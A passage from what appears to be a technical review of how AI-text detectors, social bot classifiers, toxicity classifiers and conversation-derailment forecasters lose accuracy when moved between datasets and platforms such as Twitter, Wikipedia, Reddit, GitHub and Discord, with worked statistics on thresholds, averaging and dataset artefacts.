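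A test within a single Reddit forum also supports this. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) used two datasets of human and AI answers to questions. In the first, HC3, ChatGPT wrote the AI answers, and 69% of the question-and-answer pairs come from r/explainlikeimfive, a forum for simple explanations. In the second, all the human answers come from that forum, and the model Mistral-7B wrote the AI answers. The researchers matched the lengths of human and AI answers in both datasets.

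RoBERTa trained on HC3 had an AUC of 0.999 on HC3 and 0.974 on the second dataset, but its accuracy fell from 97% to 80%. For DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.876 and accuracy from 89% to 57%. DeBERTa's average score for human answers in the second dataset was 0.85, so at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged most of them as AI-written. If its scores for human and AI answers followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would raise its accuracy to about 79%. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the threshold. The longer texts may have helped the detectors keep ranking AI answers above human ones.

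Changing the type of text lowers performance more. Macko and colleagues tested their detectors on news articles, mostly generated by the same models as the social media posts. The AUC of XLM-RoBERTa fell from 0.955 to 0.831, and to 0.793 on articles from a model that was new to it. Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no training and looks for unusually predictable word choices, improved from 0.742 on social media posts to 0.924 on the new model's articles, better than any of the trained detectors.

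### Surface differences between human and AI posts

Even carefully built datasets contain cues that have little to do with authorship. In Trokhymovych and colleagues' dataset, 4.2% of human messages contained links, compared with 0.6% of AI messages, and the human messages were slightly longer. A classifier that used only handcrafted linguistic features had an AUC of 0.858 on this dataset and 0.602 on Fox8-23.

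In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) examined such cues in short posts about disasters. They used language models to make three versions of each of 3,000 human posts: a lightly proofread copy, a new post based on the same facts, and an emotional version of the new post. The originals and proofread copies counted as human, and the other two versions as AI. Fourteen detector configurations with no training on disaster posts scored between 0.402 and 0.517, which is about chance.

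The researchers then refitted the last layer of OSM-Det on posts about other disasters, and its AUC reached 0.817. At separating only the original human posts from the factual AI ones, the refitted detector scored 0.733, while a classifier with just seven surface features, such as hashtags, punctuation and length, scored 0.784. After Zhou and Zhan evened out the surface differences they had identified, the refitted detector's score fell to 0.594, a loss of 60% of its advantage over chance.

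Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable. In 7% of the sets, the proofread human post and the factual AI post were identical word for word, so no detector could tell from the text which one a human wrote.

### Account labels on individual tweets

Fox8-23 has a related problem because it labels accounts rather than individual posts. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request, and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters seemed to be people sharing ChatGPT's output, so the phrase alone wasn't enough to identify a bot. But 1,140 of the 9,112 accounts also linked to the same three suspicious websites, and these became the bots in Fox8-23. For comparison, they added 1,140 human accounts from older datasets.

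In a test on single tweets, each tweet gets its account's label. On average, 38.4% of a bot's tweets were retweets or quotes, which mostly repeat someone else's words. Yang and Menczer also caution that they can't guarantee a language model wrote the rest.

Trokhymovych and colleagues don't state whether they removed the retweets. Suppose they kept them, and that the retweeted text scores like any other human text. A perfect detector would then rank the remaining 61.6% of bot tweets correctly and do no better than chance on the rest:

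$$0.616 \times 1 + 0.384 \times 0.5 \approx 0.81$$

Under the same assumptions, an AUC of 0.714 on all the tweets would correspond to about 0.85 on the tweets a language model wrote. Wrong labels would then explain about half of the drop from 0.969. They would explain only about an eighth of the MultiSocial classifier's drop, since its AUC would rise only from 0.582 to 0.63. The true effect may be smaller, because the bots also retweeted one another.

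### Averaging over an account

Someone looking for bots usually needs to judge whole accounts, which offer many posts as evidence. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged each detector's scores over all of an account's posts. On Fox8-23, this raised their version of XLM-RoBERTa from 0.714 to 0.972 and a multilingual version of BERT, trained on the same data, from 0.720 to 0.989.

Averaging works because the errors on single posts partly cancel. A detector might give a high score to a person's "thank you so much!" and a low one to the same person's next complaint about the bus. Let $d$ be the gap between the average scores of bot posts and human posts, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

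$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to $d/\sqrt2 = 0.583$. Averaging $n$ independent posts leaves the gap as it is but makes the curves narrower by a factor of $\sqrt n$. With 20 posts, the AUC should be $\Phi(0.583 \times \sqrt{20}) = \Phi(2.61)$, or about 0.995.

The AUC that Trokhymovych and colleagues report for multilingual BERT with 20 posts is about 0.97. By the formula, ten independent posts would be enough for that. The likely reason is that one account's posts are not independent. A person who always writes in neat, complete sentences may get a high score on every post, and averaging can't remove an error that is the same each time. If any two posts from the same account have scores with correlation $\rho$, then $n$ posts are worth only

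$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of just 0.05 reduces 20 posts to about ten. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 20. This is a rough estimate, because real scores don't follow neat bell curves and the correlation may differ between bots and people.

The same calculation for other detectors gives the following figures. Yang and Menczer had collected up to 200 tweets per account.

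| Detector | AUC, single tweets | AUC, account averages | Independent tweets needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa trained on MultiSocial | 0.582 | 0.744 | 10 |
| OSM-Det | 0.620 | 0.861 | 13 |
| Gemma 3, trained on the team's data | 0.722 | 0.941 | 7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on the team's data | 0.714 | 0.972 | 11 |
| Multilingual BERT, trained on the team's data | 0.720 | 0.989 | 15 |

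The last three detectors perform almost equally well on single tweets but clearly differ on accounts. A score for single posts is therefore a poor guide to which detector will find the most bots. Averaging helps much less when a detector starts near chance, as the MultiSocial classifier did.

Yang and Menczer found that detector scores varied more among human accounts than among bots. They averaged scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, from a detector that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The average was 57.7 for bots and 48.6 for people, with standard deviations between accounts of 2.6 and 9.7, respectively.

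Averaging magnifies any consistent difference between the two groups, whether or not it comes from AI authorship. The bots in Fox8-23 mostly promoted cryptocurrencies in 2023, while the human tweets date from years before ChatGPT. If a detector gives slightly higher scores to tweets about cryptocurrency, that small bias would add up over 200 tweets. Comparing the bots with people who tweeted about cryptocurrency in 2023 would show how much of the 0.989 depends on topic and date.

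The 1,140 bots also appear to belong to a single network. They probably had the same operator and similar instructions, so a detector that recognises one of them is likely to recognise the others. The margin of error for the account-level AUC, 0.002, treats them as separate cases and reveals little about how the detector would do on a different network. Trokhymovych and colleagues add that these bots were relatively easy to find, because they had given themselves away, and that their text came from an early generation of models. (Botometer, an older detector based mainly on account data and behaviour, still missed nearly all of them.)

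On ordinary accounts, false alarms are a bigger problem. Yang and Menczer chose the threshold that worked best on Fox8-23, where F1 was 0.84, and applied it to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, which flagged 815. They inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted only one or two very short tweets in English, and a tweet as short as "amen" could score above 60.

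A better detector would reduce this problem but not remove it, because bots are rare. If one account in a hundred were a bot, and a detector with an AUC of 0.989 and bell-shaped scores were set to catch 95% of the bots, only about 15% of the accounts it flagged would be bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against using their detectors to ban accounts automatically and want a person to review each case first.

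## Forecasting hostile conversations on Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub

A forecaster of hostile conversations uses the opening comments of a civil exchange to estimate the chance that someone will later attack someone else, so that a moderator can step in first. Hate-speech classifiers and AI-text detectors, by contrast, classify existing posts.

*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) gives an example from Wikipedia in which two editors disagree about how long a political crisis in Belgium lasted. One keeps asking for a source, and the other keeps answering dismissively. None of the first six comments is openly offensive, but a reader can sense the tension, and the exchange later ends in a personal attack.

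Nobody knows in advance how long a conversation will last, so a forecasting model makes a new prediction after every comment. Researchers usually reduce these predictions to one by taking the highest, so a single high prediction at any point counts as a forecast of hostility. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, mainly use the average instead, which is high only if the predictions rise early and stay high. They trained each model on conversations from one of three sites and tested it on all three.

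### What counts as hostile on each site

| | Wikipedia | ChangeMyView (Reddit) | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4,188 | 19,578 | 898 |
| Available for training | 2,508 | 11,802 | 538 |
| What people are doing | Negotiating the content of articles | Debating an opinion | Reporting bugs and reviewing code |
| Hostile event | Personal attack, according to crowdworkers | Comment that a moderator removed as rude or hostile | Toxic comment, mostly in a thread that moderators locked |
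| Share with the event | 50% | 50% | 22% |
| Origin of the civil examples | Same talk page | Same original post | Same software project |

The Wikipedia dataset has the strictest labels. *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment* (Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, 2021) reports that software first looked for conversations in which one comment scored above 0.6 for toxicity and all earlier comments scored below 0.4. Crowdworkers then confirmed that the opening was civil and judged whether a personal attack followed.

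On ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The labels come from the forum's moderators, so a rude comment that no moderator noticed counts as civil. Nobody checked that the comments before the final one were polite. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard ran a toxicity classifier on an earlier, smaller version of the dataset and found toxic language in those comments in 31.9% of conversations, compared with 0.1% on Wikipedia.

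A rude remark on ChangeMyView may not lead to further hostility. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) point out in *Wait! There's a Way Out* that the Wikipedia dataset is unlikely to contain conversations that grow tense and then recover, because its filter removed any conversation with a rude comment before the final one. A classifier trained on that dataset has almost no chance to learn that tense conversations can recover.

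The GitHub dataset in *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025) started with 404 threads that moderators had locked as too heated, spam or off-topic. GPT-4o flagged toxic comments, and two researchers checked them. The civil threads came from the same projects but did not have to share a topic with the toxic ones. Many are probably routine bug reports, which are easier to tell from a quarrel than a civil debate on the same subject would be.

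Quarrels on GitHub usually start with the work itself. In 127 of the 202 toxic threads, Imran and colleagues found an uncivil comment before the first toxic one. The trigger was a failed tool or an error message in 31% of these threads and a technical disagreement in 25%. People from outside the project started 76% of all toxic threads, compared with 52% of civil ones. In the remaining 75 toxic threads, the first toxic comment came without visible warning, so even a careful reader could hardly have predicted it.

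Conversations on GitHub can also take longer to turn hostile. In *Toxicity Ahead*, a follow-up with a revised dataset, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) found that in a quarter of derailed threads, more than a week passed between the first warning sign and the first toxic comment. A Wikipedia discussion is probably over after two or three days of silence. They also note that programmers use words like "kill" and "dump" as technical terms, which can mislead a general toxicity classifier.

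Even plain disagreement probably predicts hostility better on some sites than on others. In the first GitHub dataset, 66% of the comments that marked a turn for the worse used words like "you", compared with 41% of all comments, and 62% contained a negation such as "not", compared with 40%. These words are useful warning signs in threads that are mostly about code. On ChangeMyView, the purpose of the forum is to contradict other people, so the same words should be much less useful for predicting hostility.

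### Scores on the same site and on the others

Yuan and colleagues trained each model on several amounts of data, from 300 conversations up to 500 for GitHub, 2,500 for Wikipedia and 11,802 for ChangeMyView. They then averaged the scores along the learning curve:

$$\text{average score}=\frac{1}{\ln n_{\max}-\ln 300}\int_{\ln 300}^{\ln n_{\max}} s(n)\,d(\ln n)$$

Here $s(n)$ is the score after training on $n$ conversations. The logarithm gives each doubling of the data the same weight, and the full ChangeMyView dataset counts for only about a fifth of that site's average. The table shows results for the large version of plain RoBERTa, with macro-F1 first and area under the precision-recall curve second, both in percent.

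| Trained on | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on ChangeMyView | Tested on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 61.8 / 64.1 | 49.1 / 61.1 | 59.1 / 41.6 |
| ChangeMyView | 61.0 / 65.9 | 65.1 / 66.7 | 58.8 / 42.9 |
| GitHub | 46.0 / 59.1 | 34.5 / 56.3 | 71.1 / 57.2 |
| Always "civil" | 33.3 / 50.0 | 33.3 / 50.0 | 43.4 / 23.3 |

In-domain scores are modest, with precision-recall area only 14 to 17 points above chance on Wikipedia and ChangeMyView. This is partly because the scores are averaged over small training sets, but larger models trained on all the data do only a little better. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on the full ChangeMyView dataset. The best, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, was right about 71% of the time, and RoBERTa about 69%, where guessing would give 50%.

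People also find the task hard. Kim and colleagues had nine volunteers reveal ChangeMyView conversations one comment at a time and decide after each comment whether to raise an alarm. By the second scored round, the volunteers were right about 70% of the time, roughly as often as Gemma 2. With 90 judgements, the margin of error is about nine points. The volunteers raised false alarms in 16% of civil conversations, compared with the model's 36%, but missed more of the hostile ones.

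The volunteers seemed better than the model at judging when to wait, since the model's estimate of the risk fell with the next comment after 61% of its own alarms but only 24% of theirs. Kim and colleagues therefore had a language model write ten possible next replies whenever Gemma 2 was about to raise an alarm, and held the alarm back if at least eight of the replies brought the estimate below the threshold. On the full test set, false alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% of civil conversations, and accuracy stayed at 70.9%. They tested the method mainly on ChangeMyView, where tense moments often pass, and caution that other communities may have different norms about what counts as tension.

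RoBERTa trained on ChangeMyView worked well on Wikipedia. Its macro-F1 was less than a point below that of the model trained on Wikipedia, and its area under the precision-recall curve was almost two points higher. ChangeMyView's much larger training set isn't the main reason. When both models were trained on only 300 conversations, the ChangeMyView model still had a slightly higher precision-recall area on Wikipedia (63.1 versus 62.3), although its macro-F1 was three points lower.

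The reverse transfer, from Wikipedia to ChangeMyView, lost 16 points of macro-F1. Wikipedia's strict filtering may be part of the reason, since it leaves few rude comments in the training data, while ChangeMyView has rude comments that often don't lead to hostility. Researchers could test this by scoring the model separately on ChangeMyView conversations with and without an early toxic comment.

### When the threshold fails but the ranking survives

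The worst result in the table is the GitHub model's macro-F1 of 34.5 on ChangeMyView. Giving every conversation the same label would score 33.3, and labeling all but a random one in 80 "civil" would score 34.5. So at the threshold chosen on GitHub, the model must have put nearly all ChangeMyView conversations in one class.

Yuan and colleagues don't report whether that class was civil or hostile. Hostile threads are a minority in the GitHub data, which tends to lower the model's scores, and low scores would lead it to label everything on ChangeMyView civil. But if the model learned to treat contradiction and the word "you" as warning signs, it would label everything hostile, because the forum is full of arguments.

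The model's precision-recall area was 56.3, where chance is 50, so it still ranked hostile conversations slightly above civil ones. The small size of the GitHub dataset doesn't explain the near-constant answers, because when each model was trained on 300 conversations, the GitHub model had a macro-F1 of 34.7 on ChangeMyView and the Wikipedia model had 51.9. Averaging the predictions doesn't explain them either, because using the highest prediction instead raises the GitHub model's macro-F1 only to 36.7.

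The threshold also seems to explain much of the loss from Wikipedia to ChangeMyView. Yuan and colleagues trained CRAFT, an older and smaller model introduced by Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, on 300 ChangeMyView conversations. It ranked that site's conversations about as well as the Wikipedia-trained RoBERTa did, with a precision-recall area of 60.1 against 61.1. But CRAFT's threshold came from ChangeMyView, and its macro-F1 was 59.5, against RoBERTa's 49.1. This rough comparison suggests that about ten of the 16 lost points come from the threshold and about six from worse ranking. As in the two-cue example, a new threshold could recover only the points lost to the threshold.

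Large language models that forecast from a prompt have the same difficulty, even without training on a source site. In *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025), GPT-4o received a few balanced examples and predicted that 73.6% of Wikipedia conversations would turn hostile, although only half did.

The best threshold can even change between two datasets from the same site. In *Toxicity Ahead*, a language model summarised the tone of a GitHub thread, leaving out technical content, and estimated the probability of toxicity from the summary. Of the four thresholds tested with Llama 3.3, 0.3 worked best on the team's own data (F1 0.85), while 0.5 worked best on 308 GitHub threads collected by other researchers (F1 0.78). With Qwen 2.5, 0.3 was best on both datasets, but lowering it to 0.1 on the second cut F1 from 0.80 to 0.38.

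### Does distance between datasets predict the loss?

Yuan and colleagues compared the three datasets in two ways, using 3,000 random comments from each. To compare their meaning, they used a pretrained language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in space, and comments with similar meanings lie close together. The Wasserstein distance between two datasets is the smallest average distance that the points in one would have to move to match the points in the other.

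For vocabulary, they used a distance based on the chi-square statistic, which compares how often each word occurs in a dataset with how often it would occur if both datasets used it at the same rate:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{\text{words}}\;\sum_{\text{datasets}}\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

Suppose "merge" occurs 90 times in the GitHub sample and 10 times in a Wikipedia sample with the same number of words. The expected count is 50 in each, so this word adds 32 + 32 = 64 to the total.

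Wikipedia and ChangeMyView were closest to each other, and GitHub was slightly closer to Wikipedia than to ChangeMyView. The following table compares this with how well RoBERTa transfers between sites. It measures how far RoBERTa's area under the precision-recall curve exceeds chance on the target site, divided by the same figure for a RoBERTa trained on that site. It uses 300 training conversations from every site so that dataset size doesn't affect the comparison.

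| Pair of datasets, closest first | Advantage over chance that survives, one way | The other way | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and ChangeMyView | 79% (to ChangeMyView) | 107% (to Wikipedia) | 93% |
| Wikipedia and GitHub | 44% (to GitHub) | 69% (to Wikipedia) | 57% |
| ChangeMyView and GitHub | 47% (to GitHub) | 44% (to ChangeMyView) | 45% |

The means fall in the order that distance predicts, but with only three pairs, a measure unrelated to transfer would get the order right by chance one time in six. For two of the pairs, results also differ by 25 points or more between the two directions, which a single distance can't explain.

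Neither measure uses the labels, so neither can detect concept shift. The GitHub data differs from the other two sites' data both in vocabulary and in how researchers chose the hostile and civil threads, so its larger losses may have little to do with talk about code. The GitHub test set also has only about 180 threads, about 42 of them toxic, so a few unusual threads could noticeably change these percentages.

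### Training on what each comment does

If words have different implications in different communities, a forecaster might do better with features more abstract than words. Hessel and Lee (2019), in *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features*, found early evidence for this in a related task, predicting which posts in six Reddit communities would draw a mix of upvotes and downvotes. The phrase "my parents" was a sign of controversy in a personal finance forum, where people might write about living with them, but a sign of agreement in a relationships forum. Of the features taken from the discussion, the text of the early comments was the best predictor within a community, but the speed and shape of the replies transferred better between communities.

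Yuan and colleagues used speech acts, the things people do by saying something, such as asking, promising, complaining or insulting. "This was broken in March and it's still broken" and "You've reverted my edit three times without a reason" have almost no words in common, but both are complaints. A forecasting model that detects complaints could apply what it learned from one to the other.

The researchers listed 50 speech acts, plus "other", and had a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, label every sentence in the training conversations. They told the model to label the meaning a listener would probably take from the sentence, so a sarcastic "you're right" should count as disagreement. One of the researchers labelled 85 sentences by hand to check the results. Agreement with the model was moderate on the full list (kappa 0.53) and high on five broad categories (kappa 0.88).

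The forecasters learn to predict these labels during training and don't need them afterwards. This matters for speed, because gpt-oss-120b took about seven seconds per comment. In both of the designs that Yuan and colleagues tried, RoBERTa first turns each comment into a list of numbers. A second, smaller network then processes these lists in order, so that each comment's representation reflects the ones around it. The designs differ in what happens next:

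- In the parallel design, one output layer predicts the speech acts and another predicts hostility, both from the same representation. Training starts with speech acts alone. It then minimises the penalty for hostility plus a tenth of the penalty for speech acts. The forecast can still use anything in the text.
- In the sequential design, the network first converts each comment into 51 probabilities, one per speech act, and predicts hostility from those probabilities alone. A word like "merge" can affect the forecast only by changing them.

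Yuan and colleagues also trained the parallel design without speech-act labels, which shows how much of any gain comes from those labels. The scores are again macro-F1 and area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over training set sizes.

| Transfer | Plain RoBERTa | Parallel design without speech acts | Parallel | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia to ChangeMyView | 49.1 / 61.1 | 47.2 / 59.7 | 51.2 / 62.5 | 46.9 / 59.9 |
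| ChangeMyView to Wikipedia | 61.0 / 65.9 | 60.0 / 66.4 | 61.5 / 67.1 | 59.8 / 65.3 |
| Wikipedia to GitHub | 59.1 / 41.6 | 57.5 / 41.2 | 62.9 / 54.2 | 65.5 / 56.6 |
| ChangeMyView to GitHub | 58.8 / 42.9 | 57.7 / 41.9 | 60.4 / 48.4 | 64.2 / 53.1 |
| GitHub to Wikipedia | 46.0 / 59.1 | 50.3 / 61.5 | 50.7 / 66.5 | 56.7 / 60.2 |
| GitHub to ChangeMyView | 34.5 / 56.3 | 36.2 / 53.9 | 34.2 / 57.6 | 34.9 / 56.0 |

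The largest gains are for forecasts on GitHub. A sequential model trained on Wikipedia reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 56.6 there, almost the same as the 57.2 of plain RoBERTa trained on GitHub. Between Wikipedia and ChangeMyView, where the language is more alike, the sequential model did slightly worse than plain RoBERTa and the parallel model slightly better. Reducing a comment to 51 probabilities removes misleading vocabulary but also useful wording, so it helps only when the vocabulary differs a lot between sites.

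Even with speech acts, a classification threshold set on one site can work poorly on another. The parallel model trained on GitHub ranked Wikipedia conversations almost as well as the one trained on Wikipedia, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 66.5 against 66.9, but its macro-F1 was 50.7 against 62.5. When trained on GitHub and tested on ChangeMyView, every model had a macro-F1 between 34 and 36.

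The gains may not come from speech acts as such. The list includes insulting, criticising and threatening, and the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to look for covert aggression, so the smaller models may have learned to copy a much larger model's judgement of how hostile a comment is. A shorter list of 18 speech acts gave similar areas under the precision-recall curve, so the finer distinctions seem to matter little. Training the same design on a single hostility rating from gpt-oss-120b would show whether the speech acts add anything beyond hostility.

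The benefit also shrinks with more training data. When trained on all 11,802 ChangeMyView conversations, plain RoBERTa slightly outperformed the parallel model on ChangeMyView, and the parallel model lost its advantage on GitHub. The sequential model kept more of its advantage.

The results also depend on how the predictions are combined into a single answer. When Yuan and colleagues used the highest prediction instead of the average, the three main models trained on ChangeMyView all had areas under the precision-recall curve of about 44 on GitHub. With the same method, plain RoBERTa trained on GitHub scored 62.1 on that site, well above the parallel model's 50.8. The highest prediction is the relevant measure for a moderator who gets an alert the first time a forecast crosses the threshold. That moderator would see little of the improvement on GitHub from training on ChangeMyView with speech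 acts.

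## Whether the site, the community or the dataset causes the failure

If a forecaster fails to transfer between Wikipedia and GitHub, the cause could be the sites' software, their users or how researchers selected the hostile conversations. Some studies narrow this down by holding one factor constant, comparing several datasets from a single site, the same communities on two sites, or communities that share a site but enforce different rules.

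### One site, many datasets

A Twitter bot is an account run by software, whether or not an AI writes its posts. Researchers have published many collections of accounts labelled "bot" or "human", and classifiers trained on them often score close to 100%. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) investigated where these scores come from by fitting small decision trees to eleven of the collections. Each tree classified an account using at most four yes/no questions in a row. Ten of the collections had a published accuracy, and for seven of those the tree came within five points of the best published result.

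In cresci-2017, one of the most widely used collections of human and bot accounts, checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" separated humans from bots with 98% accuracy. The check worked because the human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters. When someone tweeted about an earthquake, an automated account replied to ask for details, and the researchers counted people who answered as human. On an ordinary sample of Twitter users, the same check would classify almost everyone as a bot.

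Other trees relied on similar accidents of data collection. For twibot-2020, checking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy. The search for accounts had started from well-known users, and verified accounts were automatically labelled human. For caverlee-2011, the account creation date was an important cue. Decoy accounts caught the spammers over about eight months from December 2009, and very few of the spam accounts were created more than a month before the project began.

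Hays and colleagues then trained larger models on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. These models received only four numbers per account: the counts of its followers, the accounts it followed, its tweets and the lists it appeared on. Although the earthquake tree uses the words of tweets, the tests across datasets do not, so most of the study's evidence concerns account data.

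| Dataset left out | Where its accounts came from | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gilani-2017 | Twitter's live stream | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | People and bots retweeting Italian tweets | 0.53 |
| twibot-2020 | The network around well-known users | 0.55 |
| feedback-2019 | Accounts that users reported as misclassified by Botometer | 0.56 |
| stock-2018 | Accounts tweeting heavily about shares | 0.56 |
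| caverlee-2011 | Decoy accounts | 0.57 |
| yang-2013 | A crawl of the network, with bots identified by malicious links | 0.62 |
| midterm-2018 | Hashtags about the 2018 US elections | 0.77 |
| cresci-2015 | Purchased fake followers, volunteers and Italian election tweets | 0.83 |
| cresci-2017 | Purchased fake followers, spammers and the earthquake project | 0.84 |

The models scored between 0.71 and 0.83 on held-back accounts from the datasets they had trained on, but were barely better than guessing on six of the ten left-out datasets. They scored highest on cresci-2015 and cresci-2017 because those two datasets contain the same purchased fake followers, so leaving out one still left many of its bots in the training data. Hays and colleagues attribute the 0.77 for midterm-2018 to similar collection and labelling methods.

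The result for yang-2013 looks partly like a misplaced threshold. Accuracy was only 32%, but balanced accuracy was 0.62. Since the dataset has 10,000 humans and 1,000 bots, the model must have found about 99% of the bots and wrongly flagged about 75% of the humans. It was trained on the other nine datasets, where about two-thirds of the accounts are bots, so its threshold suited a much higher share of bots than yang-2013 contains.

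The datasets also differ so much that a small decision tree can often tell which one a spam bot came from. Across seven collections, its balanced accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.14 for guessing. The accounts in one collection, for example, tweeted a lot in Italian, and those in another had all liked several tweets. In Ben-David and colleagues' terms, the divergence between two datasets can be large even when both come from the same site.

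A classifier trained on one Twitter dataset can therefore fall to near chance on another. Collection methods may not have caused the whole drop, because the datasets span about a decade in which both Twitter and its bots changed. A spammer from 2010 and a political bot from 2018 may have little in common, however carefully researchers sample them. But the earthquake and verification questions show that some of the strongest cues came from the researchers' procedures.

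Later work suggests the problem persists. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review, lists scarce datasets, difficult labelling and weak generalisation as open issues, and *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) reports that detectors still often do poorly on datasets they were not trained on. The old datasets also remain in use. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on cresci-2017, caverlee-2011 and twibot-2020. They also tested the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 on twibot-2020 without labelled examples, and it classified 56% of accounts correctly. Checking only whether an account is verified does much better, at 82%. The language model may be poor at spotting bots, but it also had no examples of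 how this dataset's makers had assigned the labels.

### The same communities on Reddit and Discord

Researchers can study the effect of the site itself by following one community across two sites. Singh, Ghafouri and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in the Toxic Language of Cross-Platform Communities*, searched the 200 largest subreddits for links to an official server on Discord, a group chat service. They chose 15 communities that were active on both Reddit and Discord, on subjects such as music, history, video games and the war in Ukraine, and collected several months of posts from 2022.

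Reddit comments are much longer than Discord messages, so the researchers split both into sentences before scoring them with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. The Reddit sentences were still longer, averaging 12.4 words compared with 6.7 on Discord. The table shows the share of sentences in the study's broad "hateful" category and the share of Reddit comments that moderators removed.

| Community | Hateful, Reddit | Hateful, Discord | Removed, Reddit |
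|---|---|---|---|
| overwatch (a game) | 1.2% | 25.8% | 1.0% |
| music | 0.9% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| europe | 1.0% | 19.4% | 4.4% |
| rickandmorty (a cartoon) | 9.8% | 17.2% | 2.4% |
| sports | 7.1% | 10.7% | 21.2% |
| history | 0.6% | 6.4% | 17.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 3.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% |

Discord had a higher rate than Reddit in all 15 communities. The communities' rates on the two sites were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of about 0.01, although with so few communities the true correlation could be moderately positive or negative.

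Reddit's stricter moderation explains some of the gap, since Discord moderators removed almost nothing. Singh and colleagues therefore recalculated Reddit's rates as if every sentence in every removed comment had been hateful. This surely overcorrects, because moderators also remove off-topic comments, but Discord still had the higher rate in ten communities.

The subject of conversation changed much less. The researchers tagged the words in hateful sentences by topic and compared the mix of tags on the two sites. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix, the similarity was between 0.91 and 0.99 for every community. But conversations on Discord strayed further from the community's subject, and the hostile language there was more explicit.

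In the overwatch community, the most toxic 5% of users produced 85% of the toxic content on Discord and 27% on Reddit. A classifier trained on that Discord server could learn the habits of a few people, as classifiers did with the two users who wrote most of the hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

The difference in rates would also change a classifier's precision. The classifier in the earlier example catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. At the average rates in the table, about 62% of the sentences it flagged on Discord would be hateful, compared with only 22% on Reddit. If a threshold set on a community's Discord server were reused on Reddit, most of the alerts its Reddit moderators received would therefore be false alarms.

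Like the toxicity rates in earlier studies, these figures come from a classifier. One of the study's examples of toxic content on Discord is "polish cow weed", which is probably a joke and hard to read as an attack. Short fragments and casual swearing could inflate the rate for Discord, and people would have to label a sample from both sites to find out by how much.

The design keeps the community's name and subject fixed, but not its members. Only about 13% of Discord users in the writingprompts community and 8% in nosleep had the same username on Reddit, and the music community had entirely different moderators on each site. The differences could therefore come from who chooses to chat on Discord as well as from how the site works. The study also did not include training a classifier on one site and testing it on the other. Doing that for a single community, with the same people labelling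 both sets of posts, would isolate the effect of the site much better than most comparisons in this field do.

### One site, different rules

Subreddits have different rules, and moderators also enforce unwritten norms. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues recorded comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. Over ten months, they collected 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits.

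Researchers trained a separate classifier to predict comment removals in each of 100 subreddits, then ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment, wherever it had appeared. At least 96 of the classifiers would have removed comments with racist or homophobic slurs, personal attacks or abuse of moderators. The researchers found eight norms that hold across most of Reddit, 21 shared by groups of subreddits and 15 specific to single subreddits.

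Comments that only express thanks, such as "thank you so much for sharing this", tended to count as violations in two groups of subreddits and two individual ones, 23 of the 100 in total. r/askscience removes personal anecdotes, which may be the whole point of a comment on a support forum.

These are classifiers' predictions, though, and no moderator of r/askscience judged the comments from r/nba. The classifiers had an average F1 of 71% on their own subreddits, so some of their disagreements must be errors. The researchers grouped the comments into 100 topics and could not identify a norm behind 32 of them.

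*Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) used the same removals to measure how strongly individual words predict removal in each subreddit. On a scale from 0 to 1, "Trump" scored 0.58 in r/politics and 1.00 in r/Games, where politics is off topic. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, because users there accused one another of being Russian spies, and 0.69 in r/history. "Mod", short for moderator, ranged from 0.18 to 0.99 depending on the subreddit.

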